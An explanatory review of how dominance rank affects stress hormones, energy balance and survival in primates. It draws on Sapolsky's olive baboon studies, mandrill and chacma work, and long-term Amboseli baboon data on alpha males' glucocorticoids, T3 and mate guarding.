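# Physiological and energetic costs of holding high rank in primates and humans

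## Rank, stress hormones and energy: what is measured and how

Most mammals that live in groups, including monkeys and apes, form a dominance hierarchy, an order of who yields to whom over food, mates and space. Animals near the top tend to eat first, and in many species high-ranking males father more than their share of the young. But keeping rank can also require daily threats and chases, reduce feeding time, cause wounds and keep stress hormones high for years. Researchers disagree about whether high rank burdens its holder overall, and whether any such burdens limit competition for status or animals and people compete despite them. The second question is harder to answer, and it bears on a newer one, whether an artificial agent that wanted status but had no body would compete with fewer limits. Much of the disagreement is about measurement.

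### How observers work out rank

Observers determine dominance rank by noting which animal gives way in many small encounters between pairs. Among chimpanzees, the clearest sign is the pant-grunt, a call that a subordinate gives to a superior, but screaming or running away also counts as a loss. Muller, Enigk and colleagues (2021), in *Aggression, glucocorticoids, and the chronic costs of status competition*, ranked 27 wild males at Kanyawara in Uganda from 13,415 such encounters recorded over 24 years.

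Researchers used Elo rating, a method from chess, in which each male has a score that changes after every encounter. The winner gains k × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the probability of that result, calculated from the two scores beforehand, and k is a constant, here 20. Beating an equal (p = 0.5) earns 10 points, a win that was 95 per cent certain earns one point, and an upset with a 5 per cent chance earns 19. Scores therefore change quickly when the order is changing and very little when encounters go as expected. Because scores update after every encounter, researchers can also date the day on which two males swap places. Counting these swaps is one way to judge hierarchy stability, the extent to which ranks stay unchanged over a period, though each team sets its own cutoff between stable and unstable.

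The scores are then converted to ranks, with 1 (alpha) at the top and 2 (beta) below. To compare hierarchies of different sizes, Muller and colleagues standardised rank as (n − r) / (n − 1), where n is the number of adult males and r is a male's rank. Alpha always scores 1 and the bottom male 0. The scores in between depend on group size, so the third of five males scores 0.5 and the third of eleven scores 0.8, although each has two males ahead of him when they compete for food. *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric*, an analysis of 28 years of data on spotted hyenas, starts from the idea that plain rank suits competition over resources, while standardised rank suits effects of the social environment on physiology. Some effects may follow neither scale. In wild baboons, the alpha male's stress hormones are higher than a steady trend across ranks would predict,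 so researchers now often include "alpha or not" as a separate variable.

### From the brain to the bloodstream

*Stress in the social context* (MacLeod, English and colleagues, 2023) describes two systems that respond to a threat. The faster one runs through the sympathetic nerves to the core of the adrenal glands, above the kidneys. Within seconds, the glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline, heartbeat and breathing speed up, and more blood flows to the muscles.

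The slower system takes minutes to hours. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor, which makes the pituitary gland just beneath it release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood. ACTH causes the outer layer of the adrenal glands to make glucocorticoids, mainly cortisol in primates. Rising glucocorticoids then reduce activity in both systems.

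Glucocorticoids (stress hormones, for short) mainly regulate the body's fuel supply. They raise blood glucose, release fatty acids from body fat, and stop tissues from taking up and storing glucose, so that fuel stays in circulation for muscles that need it immediately. They also reduce energy-demanding processes that can wait, such as growth, reproduction and immune defence. The review *In search of relationships between the acute adrenocortical response and fitness* found little direct evidence that the short-term rise in these hormones improves survival or reproduction, although almost everyone assumes that it benefits an animal in the middle of a fight.

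When a challenge persists or keeps coming back, the same physiological actions that fuel an escape can lead to clogged arteries, wasted muscle and weak immunity. Pacific salmon are the extreme case. *Glucocorticoids, the evolution of the stress-response, and the primate predicament* (Sapolsky, 2021) describes how a massive release of glucocorticoids during the run upstream kills them after spawning. Salmon whose adrenal glands researchers removed on the way did not die on schedule. A primate with a decade of breeding ahead has much more to lose from these hormones than a salmon that breeds only once.

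In March 2021, Sapolsky wrote that there was minimal direct evidence that lasting glucocorticoid exposure shortens the lives of wild primates. A month later, a study reported on 242 female baboons in Amboseli, Kenya, whose hormones researchers had followed for more than 20 years. Females with high lifelong glucocorticoid levels had a greater risk of dying (Duke Today, 2021). This is a correlation, and a hard life could raise hormones and shorten lifespan by separate routes. However, some experimental evidence suggests that the hormones themselves reduce survival. Muller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which artificially raising glucocorticoids lowered animals' survival, and the effect was larger the longer researchers followed the animals.

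Biologists use two models to describe how stress hormones go from helping an animal to harming it. The older one is allostatic load. Allostasis is the work of keeping vital quantities such as blood glucose within safe limits by adjusting other things, including hormones, and allostatic load is the wear that builds up when chronic stressors constantly demand this work. The newer reactive scope model is more specific about when wear occurs. It gives hormones a range for predictable daily and seasonal needs and a higher, reactive range for emergencies. *Further integrating social context into comparative and environmental physiology* (Killen, Cortese and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in this model, damage accumulates while hormones stay in the reactive range, not simply because an animal fights or is bullied. Wear also leaves an animal less able to cope with the next stressor, so two males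 with identical cortisol levels may be in quite different danger.

Cortisol can be high without stress. In animals that are active by day, it normally peaks every morning, after a night without food.

### Telling hunger from threat

A male's cortisol may be high because he is hungry, worn out from chasing rivals, or afraid of the male above him. Each of these raises cortisol because the body needs fuel or may soon need it. Researchers therefore can't identify the cause from cortisol alone, which is the central weakness of decades of work on rank. Glucocorticoids such as cortisol became the standard measure partly because they are much easier to assay than adrenaline.

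Glucocorticoids can rise because of an energy shortage or social threat. Measuring a second hormone that responds to energy but not to social threat can help distinguish the two. One such hormone is triiodothyronine (T3), the thyroid hormone that sets metabolic rate. When an animal takes in less energy than it uses, T3 falls and the body burns less. Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons*, relied on the fact that social threat has little effect on thyroid hormones. High glucocorticoids therefore point to an energy shortage if T3 is low and to social threat if T3 is normal.

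C-peptide serves a similar purpose. The pancreas produces one molecule of it for every molecule of insulin, and insulin output tracks how well supplied with energy the body is, so C-peptide levels fall when energy is short. Urlacher, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Minimally invasive biomarkers in human and non‐human primate evolutionary biology* that field researchers can use C-peptide because it lasts longer in the blood than insulin, which breaks down quickly, and passes intact into urine. Laboratories have not standardised their C-peptide tests, so comparing values across studies tells us little. Comparisons between high- and low-ranking animals within one study are much more reliable.

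T3 can be hard to interpret because it also rises with exertion, fever and cold, as described in *Normalized difference vegetation index, temperature and age affect faecal thyroid hormone concentrations*, a study of African elephants. Cold can completely mask the effect of hunger. *Faecal adrenal and thyroid hormones as markers of cold stress* reports high T3 in emaciated manatees with empty guts, although starvation alone should have lowered it. Exertion is the complicating factor in research on rank, because chasing rivals tends to raise T3 while missed meals lower it. Low T3 in a male that fights hard is therefore good evidence of an energy deficit, but a male with normal T3 may still have one.

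Researchers also disagree about how distinct energetic stress is from social stress. Muller and colleagues call the distinction tenuous, arguing that a glucocorticoid response to social threats would not have evolved unless those threats reliably predicted a real need for energy. Sapolsky thinks primates are different because they can worry for months about threats that never arrive. He regards their response as a misfiring of a system that evolved to deal with predators and famine. If he is right, a frightened subordinate may suffer physical harm without any benefit. T3 measurements can show that such an animal is not short of energy, but not whether its worry was useful.

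### Urine, faeces, hair and blood

Capturing a wild animal to take its blood raises the very hormone at issue, and a single draw catches a single moment. Field researchers mostly collect what animals leave behind. Urlacher and colleagues give the period that each type of sample covers:

| Sample | Period it reflects | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blood (dried spot) | Minutes to hours | Needs a finger prick, so little used with other primates |
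| Urine | Hours to 4 days | Varies with how dilute it is |
| Faeces | 12 to 72 hours | Blurs brief events |
| Hair | Up to 3 months | Few reference values |

These differences can affect a study's results. Christensen, Bracken and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous investigation of urinary and faecal glucocorticoid metabolite concentrations*, collected 603 faecal and 385 urine samples from the same 17 wild baboons in South Africa over four months. Faecal levels of glucocorticoid breakdown products fell from winter to summer and were higher in pregnant females. Urinary levels showed neither pattern, but they followed the daily rhythm, which faecal levels did not, and rose on rainy days. Rank made no difference to either measure. However, 15 of the 17 animals were female, and rank effects in female baboons seem to emerge only from long-term data. When a short study finds no link between rank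 and stress hormones, the reason is often that it was too short to detect one.

Even a good sample needs a test suited to the species, because species break down cortisol into different products and a laboratory test may miss the ones that matter. *Seasonal drivers of faecal glucocorticoid metabolite concentrations in an African strepsirrhine primate* explains that researchers should first check that the reading rises after an injection of ACTH or an event known to be stressful.

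When an animal drinks a lot, its urine becomes dilute and every hormone in it looks low. A common correction is to divide the hormone by creatinine, a waste product that muscle releases at a fairly steady rate. But bigger muscles release more creatinine. In an invented example, an adult and an adolescent male both have 100 nanograms of cortisol per millilitre of equally concentrated urine. If the adult has 2 milligrams of creatinine per millilitre and the adolescent has 1, the corrected figures are 50 and 100, and the adolescent appears twice as stressed. Because adolescents usually rank low, this error can hide a real tendency for high-ranking males to have more cortisol. Muller and colleagues suspect that it did so in a study of chimpanzees in Ivory Coast. They corrected their own samples by specific gravity, the density of urine relative to water, which muscle mass does not distort in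 this way.

Chronic stress can eventually lower cortisol and flatten both its daily rhythm and its response to new challenges, according to Urlacher and colleagues. A low reading may therefore come from a calm animal or from one that has been under strain for years. Telling the two apart requires repeated samples from the same individual, ideally with an independent record of its health.

### Three rival hypotheses

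Early work on status and health started with low-ranking individuals. The stress-of-subordination hypothesis holds that low-ranking animals have higher stress hormone levels than dominants because they eat worse and can neither predict nor control what others will do to them. It implies that subordinates' levels stay elevated and should rise further when food is scarce, since dominants take the best feeding spots.

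According to the costs-of-dominance hypothesis, high-ranking animals bear the greatest burden wherever winning and keeping rank takes much effort. If this is right, glucocorticoids should rise with rank, and behaviors such as threatening rivals and guarding mates should account for the rise. Measures of energy status should often be worse in high-ranking animals as well.

Cavigelli and Caruso proposed a compromise in 2015, in which dominants' stress hormones peak sharply during mating competition or when the hierarchy is unstable, then return to a low baseline. Subordinates peak less, but their levels stay elevated. If this is right, a researcher who sampled only in the mating season would find higher hormone levels in dominant males and might conclude that they were the ones at risk, even though the slow damage was accumulating in subordinates.

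*The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, a review, offers a reason to take the low baseline seriously. It notes that a fight for rank is physically taxing for both sides, but that a secure winner can often hold the position by intimidation, sometimes with little more than eye contact. How much effort this takes presumably depends on how often rivals challenge the winner.

To separate the three hypotheses, researchers need to measure hormones during quiet periods, when no females are fertile and ranks are stable. If dominants still have higher levels then, the results support the costs-of-dominance hypothesis. If dominants have higher levels during contests but lower levels in quiet periods, the results support the compromise. Higher levels in subordinates throughout would support the original idea. Few teams have done this because it takes years of samples from known individuals. The hypotheses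 may also be less mutually exclusive than their names suggest. Dominants could have high cortisol from hunger and subordinates from fear, in which case a study that measured only cortisol would find no effect of rank and miss both the hunger and the fear.

### When a cost is a limit

None of this yet shows that the costs of high rank limit how far animals pursue status or how long they keep it, and many costs do neither. If an alpha male fathers a dozen offspring in his prime and then dies five years early, after his last mating, the lost years have not changed how he competed. They may not affect evolution either. Sapolsky stresses that natural selection acts on the number of gene copies an individual leaves, so differences in stress physiology that do not change that number are not selected for or against. Muller and colleagues similarly note of their chimpanzees that high-ranking males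 repeatedly turn out to father more young, and that raised glucocorticoids may simply be part of the cost of that success.

The costs of high rank can set a limit on it, most directly by removing the holder. *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins* notes that in species with intense competition between males, contests over rank can end in expulsion from the group, severe injury or death. Physiological wear could also remove a holder more slowly. Muller and colleagues suggest that, since ageing and competition both raise glucocorticoids, the combined strain may limit how long a male can stay at the top, but they did not test this.

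A cost of high rank can also affect an animal's choices, if the animal feels it and backs off. *Patterns and drivers of female extra-pair mating in wild Kalahari meerkats* reports that dominant males gain 60 per cent less weight on days when roving rivals appear, and that heavier males lead the chases more often. Energy clearly limits effort here, but we cannot tell from body weights whether a thin male chooses not to chase or is unable to.

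The slowest route is through inheritance. If the physical burden of holding rank reduces reproduction, selection can change how animals compete over generations, and perhaps how much they want to. *Maintenance costs of male dominance and sexually antagonistic selection in the wild* followed bank voles from lines that researchers had bred for male dominance or subordination. Among males of the dominant line, those with a low resting metabolism sired the most offspring in the field. Selection was acting against the energy demands of being dominant, not against dominance itself. Many species have also evolved visible signals of fighting ability, which let rivals avoid some dangerous contests. Both changes reduce the energy or risk involved in competing for rank, but neither is evidence that the drive for rank weakens.

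## Olive baboons in Kenya: stress hormones in stable and unstable hierarchies

Much of what biologists believe about stable and unstable hierarchies comes from Robert Sapolsky's work on olive baboons. Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, began observing them in Kenya's Masai Mara Reserve in 1978. Olive baboons live in troops of 30 to 150 with several adult males. A female stays in her birth troop and inherits the rank just below her mother's, but a male leaves at puberty and has to win his rank among strangers. He rarely keeps it for long. In the troops Sapolsky followed, the top male kept his position for about a year on average.

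### Blood samples and reversals

In most field seasons, Sapolsky lived alone in a pup tent for three months, according to Stanford Magazine's *going wild*. To collect blood, he used a blowgun to fire an anaesthetic dart at an unsuspecting male. According to *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004), he darted only between 7 and 10 in the morning, to allow for cortisol's daily rhythm, and drew blood within three minutes of the male losing consciousness, before the shock of the dart could raise the cortisol reading. He excluded males that were ill, injured, recently in a fight, or in a consortship, the baboon form of mate guarding, in which a male stays close to a fertile female to keep rivals away.

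These rules gave him a clean measure of basal cortisol, the level when little is happening to the animal, but they also excluded the days when a high-ranking male works hardest. If fights and consortships raise cortisol only while they last, this method will miss that part of the strain of high rank, whereas faecal samples will reflect some of it.

Sapolsky worked out ranks from encounters in which one male stepped aside for another without aggression. He watched each animal for 45 periods of 20 minutes per season, or 15 hours in all. An encounter that the lower-ranking male won counted as a reversal, and a season with a high proportion of reversals counted as unstable. Even in ordinary years, reversals made up 16 to 20 per cent of encounters between males of adjacent rank.

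Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues (2011) point out in *Life at the Top* that Sapolsky's 1983 and 1992 papers together cover seven yearly seasons, only one of them unstable. High-ranking males had lower basal glucocorticoids than low-ranking males in the stable seasons, but not in the unstable one. Dixon's *Key Study*, a teaching summary of another of Sapolsky's papers, dates the upheaval to 1981, when six males together overthrew the alpha and then fought one another for his place. Their cortisol rose to about the same level as the subordinates'.

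Later accounts often overstate this result. *The Influence of Social Hierarchy on Primate Health*, a 2005 review by Sapolsky, states that dominant wild baboons show the greatest signs of stress during a major reorganisation, but in 1981 their stress hormone levels had only risen to match those of subordinates. The result also rests on a single event. The hormone record for three of the other early seasons comes from 18 males, a respectable number for wild primates, but every male darted in 1981 was living through the same upheaval, so darting more of them would not have added a second case.

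The 1992 paper compared individual males. A male was likely to have high glucocorticoids if many of his encounters with the males ranked just below him ended in reversals, meaning that he lost to rivals he used to beat. Those rivals are also the best placed to overtake him.

### Predictability and control

Sapolsky's explanation is psychological. In the 2005 review he defined a psychosocial stressor as the anticipation, justified or not, that a physical challenge is coming. Such a stressor does the most harm when an animal can neither predict nor control the challenge and has no outlet for its frustration. A dominant baboon in a stable troop has predictability, control and outlets, since he keeps his rank mostly by intimidation. Other baboons attack and displace a subordinate, who also works harder for his food and has few companions to groom him and few lower-ranking animals to take his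 frustration out on. When the hierarchy breaks down, the males at the top no longer know who will yield to them.

A stable hierarchy is predictable for the male at the bottom too, which makes it harder to attribute his stress to unpredictability. Sapolsky wrote in 2021 that a stressor is a departure from what an animal expects, and that a subordinate baboon has every reason to expect daily subordination. The explanation works only if it separates the predictability of rank from the predictability of events. A low-ranking male knows that he will lose, but not when a bigger male will bite him. Sapolsky and Share make roughly this point when they call attacks by high-ranking males on very low-ranking ones particularly stressful because they are typically unpredictable.

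The energy needed for fighting, rather than psychological stress, could also explain the cortisol levels. The six males of 1981 were both uncertain of their rank and fighting each other, and cortisol measurements alone cannot show which was responsible. The link between cortisol and challenges from lower-ranking males is ambiguous for the same reason, since a male who faces many challenges may have to exert himself to meet them.

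There is slightly more evidence about why subordinates have high cortisol. In 1984 a drought forced the baboons to work much harder for food, though they kept their weight. Dixon reports that aggression fell by 78 per cent. The subordinates' cortisol also fell, and the gap between high- and low-ranking males was the narrowest in six years of data. If hard foraging were the main reason for subordinates' high cortisol, their levels should have risen. Harassment seems the better explanation, although this evidence again comes from only one season.

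### Males of the same rank

The averages for high and low rank conceal a good deal of variation. Ray and Sapolsky (1992), in *Styles of Male Social Behavior and Their Endocrine Correlates*, found that the hormone profile thought to mark dominance in stable hierarchies was present only in dominant males with certain styles of behaviour. Dixon lists five traits that went with low cortisol in a dominant male:

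- He spent a lot of time with infants and in non-sexual contact with females.
- After losing a fight, he attacked a third animal.
- He could tell a threatening rival from one that was just passing.
- When a rival did threaten, he started the fight himself, and usually won.
- He behaved differently after a win than after a loss.

A dominant male with none of these traits had cortisol as high as a subordinate's. Cortisol differed more between dominant males with and without these traits than it did, on average, between dominant and subordinate males. Rank was therefore a rather poor predictor of a male's cortisol, even when the hierarchy was stable.

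Subordinates in stable troops typically have high basal glucocorticoids and a blunted response to new stress. *Styles of male social behavior and their endocrine correlates among low-ranking baboons* (1997) found that this profile varied with behavioural style, as it did among higher-ranking males, and that some low-ranking males did not show it.

Most of these traits fit the idea that predictability and control matter. A male who recognises real threats has fewer false alarms, and a male who picks his fights has some control over when they happen. But these studies observed temperament rather than manipulating it, so low cortisol could be a cause of the traits instead of a result. A male with low cortisol may find it easier to ignore a rival who is only walking by. The evidence about cause and effect is better for rank itself. Sapolsky's 2005 review cites work on captive animals in which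 hormone levels measured while each animal lived alone did not predict the rank it later took in a group.

Attacking a third animal after a defeat relieves the loser's stress but, unlike having friends, it does so by stressing another baboon, usually one of lower rank. Some of the subordinates' stress may therefore have been passed down by higher-ranking males.

### Forest Troop after the tuberculosis outbreak

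An accident in the 1980s changed how the males of one troop treated each other. By 1982 many males of Forest Troop, the troop Sapolsky had watched since 1978, were going at dawn to a garbage pit at a tourist lodge, where they had to compete for scraps with the males of a neighbouring troop. Sapolsky and Share compared seven of these refuse eaters with eight males that stayed away. The two sets were alike in age and average rank, but the refuse eaters were more aggressive. In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis. By 1986 all the refuse eaters were dead, 46 per cent of the troop's adult males, and no other member of Forest Troop had died of it. The disease had removed the aggressive males, which is not the same as removing the dominant ones. (Some of the fall in aggression during the 1984 drought may have come from these deaths.)

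Sapolsky stopped detailed observation of the troop and resumed it in 1993. By then, all its adult males had joined since the outbreak, but the troop was still unusually peaceful. Sapolsky and Share compared the troop's ten males from 1993 to 1996 with 31 males of Talek Troop, about 50 kilometres away, and with 19 males of Forest Troop from 1979, 1980 and 1982. The comparison excludes the unstable 1981 season, so all the hierarchies compared were stable.

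Males in the later Forest Troop fought about as often as other baboons and had about as many contests over rank, but they chose different opponents. In the comparison troops, around 80 per cent of encounters over rank were between males more than two ranks apart. A male is rarely in danger from a rival that far below him, so most of these encounters were harassment. Such encounters made up a much smaller share in the later Forest Troop, where males competed mainly with others close to them in rank. High-ranking males also gave way unusually often to males well below them, attacked females less, and exchanged more grooming with them.

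Before the outbreak, the lower-ranking half of the males had higher basal glucocorticoids than the upper half, but from 1993 to 1996 they did not. Sapolsky and Share also darted males with a drug that produces anxiety by blocking the receptors on which tranquillisers such as Valium act. On other days they darted the same males with an inactive solution. An observer who did not know which dart a male had received counted signs of anxiety such as scratching and jaw grinding. The drug made low-ranking males in Talek Troop more anxious, but not low-ranking males in Forest Troop or high-ranking males in either troop.

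Ten males is a small sample, and each of the two tests has a gap. The hormone test compares the same troop in different decades, because there were no hormone levels for Talek. The drug test compares two troops at the same time, but they might have differed in other ways. Since the gaps are different and the results agree, the conclusion that these subordinates were calmer is fairly secure, but the reason is less certain. Forest Troop now had about two females for every male, which might have eased competition. Sapolsky and Share checked five studies of other troops with ratios at least that high and found that their males behaved like those of the comparison troops, but they did not check hormones.

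In Forest Troop, stability alone did not seem to determine which baboons were stressed. Its hierarchy was as stable as those of the other troops, judged by rank reversals and by how long the alpha male kept his rank, but its subordinates no longer showed the usual signs of stress. How stressful low rank is in a stable hierarchy seems to depend on how high-ranking males behave.

It is harder to say whether high-ranking males lost anything by their restraint. Rank accounted for about a quarter of the variation in males' estimated reproductive success in the later Forest Troop, compared with about half in the comparison troops, but there were so few males that this difference could easily be due to chance. Sapolsky and Share thought a newcomer could exploit the residents' restraint. As far as they could tell, newcomers instead adopted the troop's behavior, either by watching the residents or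 because the females were friendly to them from the start.

### Chacma baboons and mandrills

Bergman and colleagues later tested the stability effect in *Correlates of stress in free-ranging male chacma baboons* (2005), using 482 faecal samples collected from 13 wild males over 14 months. They counted a period as unstable if the alpha or beta position changed hands. In the three upheavals, an immigrant took over as alpha, a resident rose to alpha, and a young male born in the group climbed the ranks. These changes were the main source of variation in glucocorticoids. Levels rose in all the males, and the effect of rank differed between stable and unstable periods.

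An upheaval can also be hard on the male who causes it. *Behavioral, endocrine, and immunological correlates of immigration by an aggressive male* (Alberts, Sapolsky and Altmann, 1992) describes one such baboon. His testosterone was three times the average for adult males, but he also had high basal cortisol and a low count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that fight infection. We can't tell from one animal how typical this is.

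The second test involved mandrills, large relatives of baboons, living in two forest enclosures in Gabon where keepers fed them every day. Setchell, Smith and colleagues, in *Stress, social behaviour, and secondary sexual traits in a male primate* (2010), took 317 samples from 16 males over 13 months. They called a month unstable if the alpha changed in that month or the one before. The alpha changed three times. In one enclosure the alpha died, probably after falling from a tree, and his successor held the position for 40 days before a third male injured and deposed him. In the other, a male who had been alpha for eight years lost the position to a male who had jumped in from the neighbouring enclosure.

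Over the whole study, rank had no effect on the mandrills' glucocorticoids. When Setchell and colleagues separated the months, they found that subordinates had higher levels in stable months and dominants had higher levels in unstable ones, and that these opposite effects had cancelled out. This was a true reversal, unlike Sapolsky's 1981 season. However, dominant males also had higher levels than subordinates whenever fertile females were present, and the upheaval in the first enclosure fell in the mating season. Both effects held up when the researchers tested them together, but their separate analysis of unstable months did not adjust for fertile females, so some of the apparent strain of instability may have come from guarding mates. The researchers also did not measure aggression, so they could not say whether uncertainty or fighting was the cause.

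Mandrills with higher glucocorticoids carried more kinds of gut parasite, though the parasites could have raised the hormones. Setchell and colleagues thought the strain of being alpha was probably worthwhile for a male, because the alpha in this colony fathers between a third and all of the young born in a season.

The chacma result is weaker than the mandrill result. Both teams found that stability changed the effect of rank, but Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues note that only the mandrill team found a significant link between rank and hormones within individual periods. In the chacma baboons, the trends in stable and unstable periods differed from each other, but neither was clearly different from zero.

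The three definitions of instability also cover different events. A quick takeover at the top makes a month unstable by the mandrill definition even if it produces few reversals. A long struggle among middle-ranking males would count as instability for Sapolsky but not for the other two teams. These differences alone should lead to some disagreement between studies. Results did differ in Amboseli, where a much larger study of wild baboons found that instability raised males' stress hormones but did not change the effect of rank.

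## Alpha male baboons in Amboseli: stress hormones, energy and lifespan

Biologists have followed the baboons of the Amboseli basin, in southern Kenya, almost every day since 1971. These are mostly yellow baboons, which interbreed there with olive baboons, the species Sapolsky studied. Males of both species have to fight for rank. Daily records let researchers work out each male's rank every month, and they can collect droppings without darting the animals. Their samples therefore cover the days when a male was guarding a fertile female, which Sapolsky left out.

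### The gap between alpha and beta

For *Life at the Top*, Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues used 4,543 samples collected over nine years from 125 adult males in five groups. Among males ranked second or lower, glucocorticoid levels rose as rank fell, which is consistent with the stress-of-subordination hypothesis. But alphas had higher levels than males ranked 2 to 8 and about the same levels as males ranked 9 to 14.

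The most useful comparison is between alphas and betas, because they are so alike. Together they father most of the group's young, and their testosterone levels were similar, yet alphas had clearly higher glucocorticoids. This difference is not just due to fixed traits of males who become alpha, because the 38 males who held both positions at different times had higher levels, on average, in their months as alpha.

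Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues called a month stable if the same males held the top three positions in the months before and after it. Glucocorticoids were higher at every rank in unstable months, and the gap between alpha and beta males stayed about the same. In Sapolsky's one unstable season, by contrast, high-ranking males lost their usual advantage over subordinates. The results may differ because the Amboseli definition counts any change among the top three as instability, so most of its unstable months were probably ordinary turnovers. A long upheaval like that of 1981 might still change the effect of rank, but such events would be too rare to show up in the average.

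Higher stress hormone levels in unstable months do not necessarily cause lasting harm. *Social instability is associated with an elevated stress response* (2025), an analysis of studies across vertebrates, found that instability was associated with a stronger stress response but not with lower survival or reproduction.

### How large the differences are

The 2011 model predicts the logarithm of a male's glucocorticoid level, so its coefficients add together and convert into percentages. The percentages depend on the base of the logarithm, which the published table does not give. Here are both versions:

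| Difference | Coefficient | Increase if base 10 | Increase if natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alpha, beyond what rank 1 predicts | 0.0437 | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| One step down in rank | 0.0043 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Unstable month | 0.0182 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Dry season | 0.0239 | 5.7% | 2.4% |

The effect of being alpha on glucocorticoids (0.0437) is about ten times the effect of dropping one rank (0.0043), whatever the base of the logarithm. An alpha's predicted level is therefore about the same as that of a male ranked 11th, which agrees with the direct comparison between alphas and males ranked 9 to 14.

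The logarithms in the 2011 study are more likely base 10 than natural. Duke Today's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* reports that, in a later study of the same population, alphas had glucocorticoid levels 6 per cent higher than males of other ranks. With natural logarithms, the 2011 coefficients would put an alpha's levels only 4 per cent above the beta's, and by even less above those of the males below. With base 10, his levels are 9.5 per cent above the beta's and 6.3 per cent above the fifth-ranked male's, so an average difference near 6 per cent is plausible. This comparison is rough because the later study used a different model and a partly different set of males.

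The coefficients also show how a study can miss the alpha's high levels. Suppose a researcher compares the top seven males in a group of 14 with the bottom seven. Averaging spreads the alpha's extra 0.0437 over seven animals, and the bottom half still comes out about 6 per cent higher. The researcher would conclude that high rank is less stressful, which is true of six of the top seven males. Many older studies, including some of Sapolsky's, compared high- and low-ranking males in this way.

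The ten per cent rise in glucocorticoids associated with being alpha is small. The dry season raises levels by more than half that amount in every male in the group. If being alpha does harm, the harm probably comes from months of slightly raised glucocorticoids, or from something else that occurs alongside them.

### Guarding females and missing meals

In 2011 Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues could only guess why alphas and betas differed in glucocorticoid levels. Sapolsky had linked high glucocorticoids to challenges from males just below, but alphas and betas faced such challenges at similar rates. Females also groomed them about equally, but alphas had 17 per cent more aggressive encounters and spent 29 per cent more time in consortships. The researchers concluded that the difference was probably due to the energy alphas spent on both fighting and mating. They suspected that low-ranking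 males were short of energy too, because they had poorer access to food.

To test this, Gesquiere and colleagues measured both T3 and glucocorticoids in a study published in January 2025. According to AZoLifeSciences' *The Cost of Being King* (2025), they had over 4,500 faecal samples from 204 males, collected from 2004 to 2018. Alphas had lower T3 and higher glucocorticoids than males of other ranks, which suggests an energy shortage. The T3 result is new, but the glucocorticoid result is not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier one because the two studies overlap in time.

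The guess about low-ranking males had less support. Their T3 was higher than that of high-ranking males below alpha, which suggests they had more energy available, not less. Their glucocorticoids were about the same. Since a lack of energy was a less likely explanation, Gesquiere and colleagues inferred by elimination that social threat was keeping low-ranking males' glucocorticoids up, but nobody measured the threat. The similar levels also differ from the 2011 result, in which glucocorticoids rose steadily from beta to the lowest rank. That rise was only 1 per cent per rank, and it may depend on which years and males a study includes.

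The guess about fighting also failed, as Duke Today reports that neither glucocorticoids nor T3 varied with how often an alpha threatened or attacked other males. Susan Alberts, a Duke University biologist who helped lead the study, suggests that these clashes may be too brief to matter, or that an established alpha can usually hold his place by intimidation. But the result applies only to the rate of aggression, which counts a passing threat the same as a serious fight. It also provides little evidence about the physical strain of becoming alpha, when a male cannot yet rely on his reputation.

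Males who spent more time guarding females had higher glucocorticoids. Baboons often have to dig up their food or pry it open, but a male in a consortship follows one female for days while she feeds and moves at her own pace. If she walks off while he is digging up a root, he must abandon it or leave her to a rival. He repeatedly loses food this way, along with the effort he has put into getting it. BBC Wildlife's *Alpha baboons* adds that he also has to stay alert and chase other males away. Gesquiere and colleagues concluded that guarding partly explains the energy demands of being alpha.

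The T3 results complicate this explanation. If guarding leaves a male short of energy, males who guard more should have lower T3. According to ZME Science's account of the study, the researchers expected this but found that males who spent more time in consortships had higher T3. One possible reason is that only males with energy to spare can guard. Another is that following and chasing raise T3, as exertion does, and so hide the effect of missed meals. Either way, the alphas' low T3 remains partly unexplained, since they guard the most and should have had the highest T3. Perhaps the deficit builds up over many consortships and shows only in males who have had one after another. The glucocorticoid results are good evidence that guarding is demanding, but the evidence that it causes the alphas' energy deficit is weaker.

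Feeding less does not always lead to an energy deficit. Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues (2014), in *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status*, used C-peptide in urine to assess energy status in three wild groups of long-tailed macaques in Indonesia. Males fed less while guarding females, but their energy status did not fall. Alpha males in this species guard females less than their rank would allow, which may be how they avoid a deficit.

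If only well-fed baboons can sustain long consortships, then energy limits how much a male gains from high rank. He may have first claim on a fertile female but lack the energy to follow her for as long as he would like, which would limit how hard he competes. The other explanation, that exertion raises T3, implies no such limit. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring T3 just before a consortship begins. If energy sets the limit, males with high T3 beforehand should guard females for longer.

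### Rank and survival

The best evidence on whether high rank shortens life comes from *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons* (Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2020), which modelled the survival of 277 adult males and 265 adult females from 1984 to 2018. The model starts with the Gompertz law, in which the risk of death at age x is a × e^(bx), so risk grows by the same proportion with each year of age. It multiplies this risk by e^(κw), where w is how many standard deviations a male's rank lies above or below the norm for his age, and κ is the strength of the effect.

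Males ranked one standard deviation higher had about a 13 per cent greater risk of death at any age (a κ of about 0.12). This estimate is uncertain because its 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value under the model, included zero, though the narrower 68 per cent interval did not. Rank made no detectable difference to females' survival.

Much of the uncertainty comes from males who disappeared. Researchers recorded the deaths of only 41 of the 277 males. Another 129 were still alive when observation ended, and 107 disappeared and may have died or joined a group that nobody was watching. The model estimates the likelihood of each outcome using what is known about the ages at which males move. If males who have just lost high rank are unusually likely to leave, the model could count some of their departures as deaths.

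Top-ranking males probably have a higher risk of dying younger, but this has not been proven. Duke Today and BBC Wildlife nevertheless state as fact that these males die younger, as does a 2026 review, *Non-Human Primates as a Comprehensive Model for Studying Epigenetic Markers of Aging*, which calls the shorter lifespan well documented.

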